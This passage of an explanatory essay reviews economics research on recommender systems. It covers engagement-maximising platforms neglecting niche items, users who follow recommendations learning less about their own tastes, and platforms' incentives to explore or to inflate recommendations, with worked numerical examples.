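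Kaye's result depends on his model of how hotels set prices, and no experiment has tested it directly. It also does not apply directly to streaming subscribers, who pay nothing extra for each film. But in shops, a gain measured while prices are fixed may not last once sellers change them.

### When a platform maximises engagement

Even with no prices, a platform may not recommend what users would value most. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a system that recommends two items at a time. Popular items are worth about the same to everyone. A niche item is worth a lot, (1 − p)/p points, to a small share p of users and −1 point to everyone else, so its average value is zero. The user picks whichever item she values more at that moment, or neither. *Engagement* is how often she picks an item.

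Suppose a popular item is worth 1. If the system shows two popular items, a user picks one of them 84% of the time. If it replaces one with a niche item, a user who dislikes niche items picks something only 76% of the time. A user who loves niche items will almost always pick the niche item, but this raises her engagement by only about 16 percentage points, however much she enjoys it. If such users are rare enough, a system that maximises engagement never shows niche items and so never identifies the users who would love them.

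The researchers propose a simple alternative in which the system shows one niche item and one popular item, then switches to two popular items once a user's choices make it less likely than at the start that she loves niche items. When users who love niche items are very rare, the switch usually comes after one round, because 91% of other users don't pick the niche item the first time. If the platform values each round 99% as much as the one before, the alternative raises average utility by 53.4% and reduces engagement by 0.12%. If the platform considers only the current round, utility rises by 29.3% and engagement falls by 10.6%.

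These large gains apply to an extreme case, where very few users love niche items and each gains an enormous amount. In less extreme cases, the model's formulas imply that a patient platform would have its own reasons to experiment. With the 99% weighting, the alternative produces more engagement as well as more utility once more than about 0.6% of users love niche items. At that threshold, those users value each niche item almost 160 times as much as a popular one. With a 90% weighting, the threshold is about 6% of users, who value niche items about 16 times as much. So in less extreme cases, the loss comes mainly from the platform being too short-sighted, much as a myopic user never tries a musical.

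Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations in which the system had no advance information about how much users valued either kind of item. The system showed a mixture for a fixed number of rounds, then recommended whichever kind the user had picked more often. When few users liked niche items and the platform was patient, this approach again increased utility considerably with little effect on engagement.

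Both versions assume that users can tell how much they will value an item as soon as they see it. But films are experience goods, which people have to try before they know how much they like them. A user who would love musicals may ignore one because she expects to dislike it. The system would then infer that she doesn't like musicals and stop showing them. To learn whether she would enjoy them, it has to get her to watch one.

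## What users learn about their own tastes when they follow recommendations

When a user follows a recommendation and watches a musical, both she and the platform find out how much she likes it. If she follows recommendations for years, most of what she knows about her tastes will come from films that a recommender picked to please her, which may not be the films that would teach her the most.

In *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*, Rafieian and Zuo (2025) compare a user who picks every film herself with one who always takes the recommendation. They measure each user's choices by her regret, the total value she loses by not always picking the best film available. They also introduce *counterfactual regret*, which measures how badly the user who follows recommendations would choose if the recommender were unavailable for a single choice and she had to rely only on her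 own experience.

Suppose the best film available tonight is worth 5 stars to both Ana and Ben. Ana has followed recommendations for a year, and the recommender offers her a film worth 4.5 stars. Without it, she would pick one worth 3.5. Ben has always chosen for himself, and he picks a film worth 4. Ana's regret tonight is 0.5 stars and her counterfactual regret is 1.5. Ben's are both 1 because he doesn't use the recommender. Ana does better than Ben with the recommender but would do worse than him without it.

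### Why the gain from following grows

Rafieian and Zuo describe each film by a list of features and each user by a list of weights, θ, one for each feature. A film's value to a user is the sum of its features, each multiplied by her weight for it, plus random noise. As in Nelson's distinction, she can see some features in advance, such as the genre, but discovers others, such as a surprise ending, only by watching. She revises her beliefs about θ after each film.

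Even a user who knew her weights exactly would make mistakes, because she can't see the hidden features when she chooses. Let g be the average value she loses per choice for this reason. If the visible and hidden features each contribute to value with a standard deviation of 1 point, g is about 1.1 points with 200 films and 1.3 with 1,000.

In the model, the recommender avoids this loss because other people's ratings also reflect the hidden features. Low-rank prediction also means that it has fewer numbers to learn about her than she has to learn about herself. Rafieian and Zuo prove that over T choices

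gain from following ≥ g · T − √(2 · σ_ε² · K · H · T)

Here σ_ε is the standard deviation of the noise, K is the number of hidden factors in the low-rank model, and H measures the recommender's initial uncertainty about which film is best for her. The first term grows in proportion to the number of choices and the second only with its square root, so the first eventually becomes larger. They conclude that depending on a recommender can be rational even for someone who knows her own tastes and can search the catalogue for free.

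The guarantee can take a long time to apply. The right-hand side is positive only after about 164 choices if g is 1 star, and about 657 if g is half a star. These figures use Rafieian and Zuo's values for films (σ_ε = 0.5 stars and K = 40) and assume a catalogue of 3,706 films and a recommender that starts with no information about the user's tastes. At one film a week, 657 choices would take more than twelve years. But this is a worst case, and users may gain much sooner.

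The proof also assumes that the same products stay available, so a user can return to her favourite indefinitely, but film viewers use up their best matches. In *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization*, Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2026) found that the gains from personalisation on an education platform came mostly in users' first weeks. The predicted quality of matches fell sharply as users ran out of the content that suited them best. On a film service, the gain per choice would probably also shrink unless good new films kept arriving.

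### The MovieLens test

Rafieian and Zuo tested their ideas on MovieLens 1M, a set of about a million ratings that 6,040 users gave to 3,706 films. They selected 400 users who had each rated more than 420 films and set aside 20 of each person's rated films at random. Each selection method had to pick one of the 20. The researchers used the person's real ratings to measure how far the pick fell short of their favourite, so they didn't have to guess how much anyone would have liked an unrated film.

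The simulated users judged films by their average rating and 50 common tags, while the recommender used matrix factorisation. The recommender soon chose better than a user who was still learning how much weight she gave the rating and each tag, and it also overtook a user who had known her weights from the start.

Users with moderately unusual tastes gained the most. People with mainstream tastes gained less because they could already learn most of what they needed from a film's average rating. For those with very unusual tastes, other people's ratings were a poor guide, so the recommender had little useful data.

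To measure learning, Rafieian and Zuo had each simulated user work through the other films the real person had rated. Self-exploring users' beliefs moved further from their starting point than followers' beliefs did. This is weak evidence by itself, because beliefs can move in the wrong direction. Counterfactual regret is a better measure because it depends on real ratings, and it gave the same result. Followers chose better than self-exploring users while they had the recommender, but worse without it.

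The researchers then made the recommender unavailable at random. When it was off 30% of the time, followers chose nearly as well overall as those who always had it, and about as well on their own as the self-exploring users. (The main text clearly gives 30% as the share of time without recommendations, though an appendix appears to reverse the percentage.) If Ana learned to choose as well as Ben this way, she would lose 0.5 stars on 70% of her choices and 1 star on the rest, for an average of 0.65. That is slightly more than she would lose with constant recommendations, but she could manage without them.

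This test uses real ratings but simulated behaviour, and the result depends heavily on how the self-exploring user behaves. She uses Thompson sampling, one of the bandit rules described earlier, so she deliberately tries films she is unsure about. The myopic users in the 2020 model don't do this, and recommendations lead them to items less like those they have already tried. A myopic user might therefore learn more about her tastes by following recommendations than by choosing alone. Rafieian and Zuo's result shows that users who follow recommendations learn less than users who explore well, but not all users explore well.

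The simulated users also probably know less about themselves than real people do. On MovieLens, people's expectations contained information about their later ratings that the platform's data did not. Someone who remembers loving a director's earlier films can use that knowledge even if 51 weights can't represent it. But tags such as "great ending" come from people who have seen the film, so the simulated users have some outside help. The follower and the self-explorer also draw on the same list of films, so their experience increasingly overlaps as the simulation goes on, and the results may understate the difference in what they learn.

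An experiment with real people provides similar evidence, though it studied how they learn about a subject, not about their own tastes. In *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*, Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner had participants learn about a subject they knew nothing about. When an algorithm controlled what participants saw, they tended to explore only a limited part of the available information, according to Ohio State University's *How personalized algorithms lead to a distorted view of reality* (2025). The overconfidence mentioned in the paper's title would make matters worse for a film viewer, because someone who thinks she already knows her tastes has little reason to test them.

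### Varied experience and repeated experience

Someone can watch many films and still learn little about her tastes if the films are too alike. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, the 2026 paper by Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, explains why. In its model, a consumer doesn't know her taste vector θ, which has one number for each good. A good can be a whole product or one part of a product, such as an actor in a film. She consumes goods in bundles and observes only the total value of each bundle, with some noise. She estimates θ from everything she has consumed so far, using ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a line to data.

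Suppose a star is worth θ₁ to a user and a director is worth θ₂, and she has only seen films they made together. If those films are worth 4 points to her on average, she knows that θ₁ + θ₂ = 4. But the star and director could be worth 2 points each, or 4 and 0, or 5 and −1. Watching another hundred of their joint films would make her estimate of the total more precise, but she still wouldn't know how to split it between them. Watching a single film with the star and a different director would start to separate the two values.

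The table shows how uncertain she is about each value after different viewing histories, assuming the noise has a variance of 1 and other directors and stars add nothing.

| Films with both | Films with the star only | Films with the director only | Variance for the star | Variance for the director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | Cannot separate | Cannot separate |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
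| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A user learns far more about how much she likes each of two people from ten varied films than from 101 films of which all but one feature both. Della Lena and colleagues prove that, for any number of experiences, trying each good by itself, equally often, gives the lowest total error. To learn her tastes fully, she must keep getting new information, without limit, about every good and every difference between goods. She will fail if she eventually stops consuming some goods, or if some always come in the same combination.

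When goods come in bundles, learning that one is better than expected can lower a consumer's estimate of another. In an example from the paper, four goods form a chain, and the consumer has tried each one alone and each neighbouring pair together. She then tries the first good again and finds it 1 point better than she expected, so her estimate for it rises by 0.38 points. She now attributes more of the first pair's value to the first good and less to the second, so her estimate for the second falls by 0.15. This leads her to attribute more of the next pair's value to the third good, and her estimate for it rises by 0.06. Her estimate for the fourth falls by 0.03 for the same reason that the second's fell. In the 2020 model, by contrast, a pleasant surprise always improves her opinion of similar items.

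Della Lena and colleagues illustrate this with the box office takings of 680 films. When Cate Blanchett appeared in *Thor: Ragnarok*, the estimated value of Robert Downey Jr. and Leonardo DiCaprio fell and that of Samuel L. Jackson rose, although none of the three counted as part of the cast. The example treats the worldwide audience as one consumer and takings as a measure of enjoyment, so it shows how the formula works but doesn't test whether people learn this way.

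A consumer can also misjudge how much she values a star and a director and never notice. Suppose she credits the star with 3 points and the director with 1, when each is worth 2. The films they make together are worth 4 points on average, as she expects, so watching them gives her no reason to revise either estimate.

A provider that knows nothing about a user's tastes can still affect how fast she learns them, because it knows what she has consumed. Bundles that repeat her most common past combination slow her learning the most, since she already knows a lot about that combination. Bundles that break up past pairings speed up her learning. In the second row of the table, she has about 400 times as much information about the combination she knows best as about the one she knows least. In the third row, she has about 7 times as much.

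Della Lena and colleagues compare the first kind of bundle to popularity-based recommendations such as Netflix's "Top 10". The comparison works for the average consumer but not for everyone, because what matters in the model is what each consumer has often consumed, which may not be what is popular with others. For someone who watches only obscure westerns, a hit musical would break up past pairings very effectively.

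### Ways to help users learn

A platform could choose recommendations partly to help users learn their own tastes. *Recommending Products When Consumers Learn Their Preference Weights* (Dzyabura and Hauser, 2019) studies shoppers who discover what matters to them while they search. For example, someone test-driving cars might realise she cares more about boot space than she thought. In simulations, shoppers did better when the system recommended products with varied attributes, or products they undervalued, instead of the product they were most likely to buy. The benefit was largest for inexperienced shoppers.

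These two kinds of recommendation require different information. The platform can find films that a user undervalues only if it knows what she expects from them, and most MovieLens users ignored questions about their expectations. It needs only her viewing history to vary the attributes. Undervalued films are the better choice when the platform can identify them, because they can both teach her something and improve tonight's viewing, as the marginal-value criterion in the previous section requires. A film chosen only for variety may waste her evening. A bad suggestion does less harm to Dzyabura and Hauser's shoppers, who learn by inspecting products before they buy one.

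Making recommendations unavailable at random requires no information about the user, and she can get the same effect by sometimes ignoring the homepage. But this helps only if she then tries something different. Without recommendations, a short-sighted user would probably go back to familiar westerns and might even learn more slowly, so varied recommendations should work better for her than none.

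A third possibility is for the platform to explore, recommending films partly to find out what she likes. She would learn too, but not necessarily what she most needs to know. If other people's ratings already predict that she will dislike musicals, the platform has no reason to test this, even though she doesn't know it. Rafieian and Zuo expect the recommender to finish exploring quickly, because it has fewer numbers to learn than she does. Exploration meant to inform the platform therefore only partly replaces recommendations meant to inform the user.

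### Whether platforms would do this

Even exploration for the platform's own benefit depends on how patient the platform and its users are. In *How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?*, Cao, Ma and colleagues (2022) model a platform that can show a user mass-market content or either of two kinds of niche content. Everyone is equally likely to enjoy the mass-market content. Each user prefers one of the two niches, but the platform doesn't know which and can find out only by showing niche content to that user.

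Suppose a user enjoys mass-market videos 70% of the time, videos from her preferred niche 80% of the time, and videos from the other niche 20% of the time. A myopic algorithm shows her videos from a niche only if the probability that she prefers that niche is at least 83%. For a forward-looking algorithm with a discount rate of 0.6, which Cao and colleagues use in one of their charts, the threshold is only 58%. If the probability is 60%, the forward-looking algorithm shows her a niche video because her reaction will improve later recommendations, even though the chance that she enjoys the next video falls from 70% to 56%.

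This makes a large difference in the long run, because both algorithms stop learning once they switch to mass-market content. Suppose the service's initial guess about each user's preferred niche has a 90% chance of being right. The model's formulas imply that the forward-looking algorithm permanently settles on niche videos for 76% of users, compared with 40% for the myopic one. The myopic algorithm permanently shows the other 60% mass-market videos, although most of them would have preferred their niche.

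Competition makes services explore less. When a user can switch between two services, each has to suit her level of patience instead of its own. If she cares only about the next video, a competing service does best with the myopic algorithm. Users' short-sightedness, which limits what they try on their own in the 2020 model, can therefore also limit what services try for them.

A forward-looking monopolist may make users worse off if they are less patient than the firm, because it may show them more niche content than they want. Under competition, forward-looking algorithms always benefit users, but when users are impatient, firms gain less from developing these algorithms than a monopolist would. Two competing firms may also both pay for a forward-looking algorithm to win users from each other, and end up with lower total profits than if neither had done so.

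*Competing Bandits* reaches a harsher conclusion about competition. In its model, users arrive one at a time and choose between two firms, and each firm learns only from the users it attracts. Fierce competition pushes both firms towards greedy algorithms, which leave users with low welfare. Firms explore more if some users come to them regardless of quality. The main difference between the two models is that users in *Competing Bandits* don't stay long enough to benefit from what a firm learns about them, whereas the user in Cao and colleagues' model does.

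In both models, the firm earns nothing from a user's knowledge of her own tastes, so there is no reason to expect it to provide the right amount. The remedy Rafieian and Zuo tested could also be expensive for a commercial service, though they suggest the business cost would be low. Zielnicki and colleagues estimated that random recommendations would reduce daily viewing on Netflix by 16%. If removing personal recommendations had the same effect, doing so on 30% of days would reduce the number of viewing days by almost 5%.

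A seller may profit from keeping customers ignorant. Suppose a shop sells two products that cost it nothing. Product A is worth 2 points to a customer and product B is worth 3, but she believes A is worth 4 and B is worth 1. The shop can charge her 4 for A as long as she overrates it, but no more than 3 for B once she knows its value. In the model of Della Lena and colleagues, a monopolist that cares enough about future profits will then preserve her mistake, for example by bundling A with something she underrates. If she believed A was worth only 2.5, the shop would do better to let her discover B. A streaming subscriber doesn't pay separately for each film, so the service has less reason to preserve her mistakes, unless it earns more from some films than others.

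### If good advice is always available

One could reasonably argue that none of this matters much. People learn about their tastes in order to make better choices, and if a recommender already makes better choices for them, they can spend their effort on something else. Rafieian and Zuo's results support this view, because the follower did better than even a user who knew her tastes perfectly. In the example, Ana would do better on average than Ben as long as she had recommendations for more than half of her choices.

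The first reply is that she will sometimes have to choose without recommendations. She might change services and start again with no history, or pick a film at a cinema or for a friend. The loss depends on how often this happens, and is probably small for someone who watches nearly everything on one service.

A more serious problem is that the advice may not be in the user's interest. Rafieian and Zuo assume that the recommender has exactly the same objective as the user. Peitz and Sobolev (2025), in *Inflated Recommendations*, show that a seller of an experience good may recommend it to people for whom it is worth less than it costs to make.

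For example, suppose a product costs 3 to make and the seller must charge everyone the same price. One hundred people know it is worth 6 to them. Another 200 can't judge it in advance, but the seller can tell from its data that it is worth 10 to 50 of them and 2 to the other 150, and who is in each group. If the seller recommends the product only to the 50 people for whom it is worth 10, its best price is 6, and it makes 150 sales and a profit of 450. If it also recommends the product to 50 people for whom it is worth 2, the average value among those who get the recommendation is 6, so they are all still willing to pay 6. Profit rises to 600, but 50 people have paid 6 for something worth 2 to them.

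These buyers follow the recommendation because it is right on average and they have no better information. A buyer who knew her tastes well enough to tell that the product was worth only 2 to her would refuse it. Preference learning therefore gives users some protection against a recommender whose interests differ from theirs, and heavy followers have less of this protection. They may also find it harder to notice when the advice gets worse, because they have little idea what they would have chosen without it.

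Users' knowledge of their tastes can also improve the recommendations. Chen and colleagues found that knowing MovieLens users' expectations made predictions of their ratings more accurate. Those users could provide that information only because they had learned something about their tastes that the platform had not. If people learned their tastes only from what a recommender showed them, they would probably have less to add.
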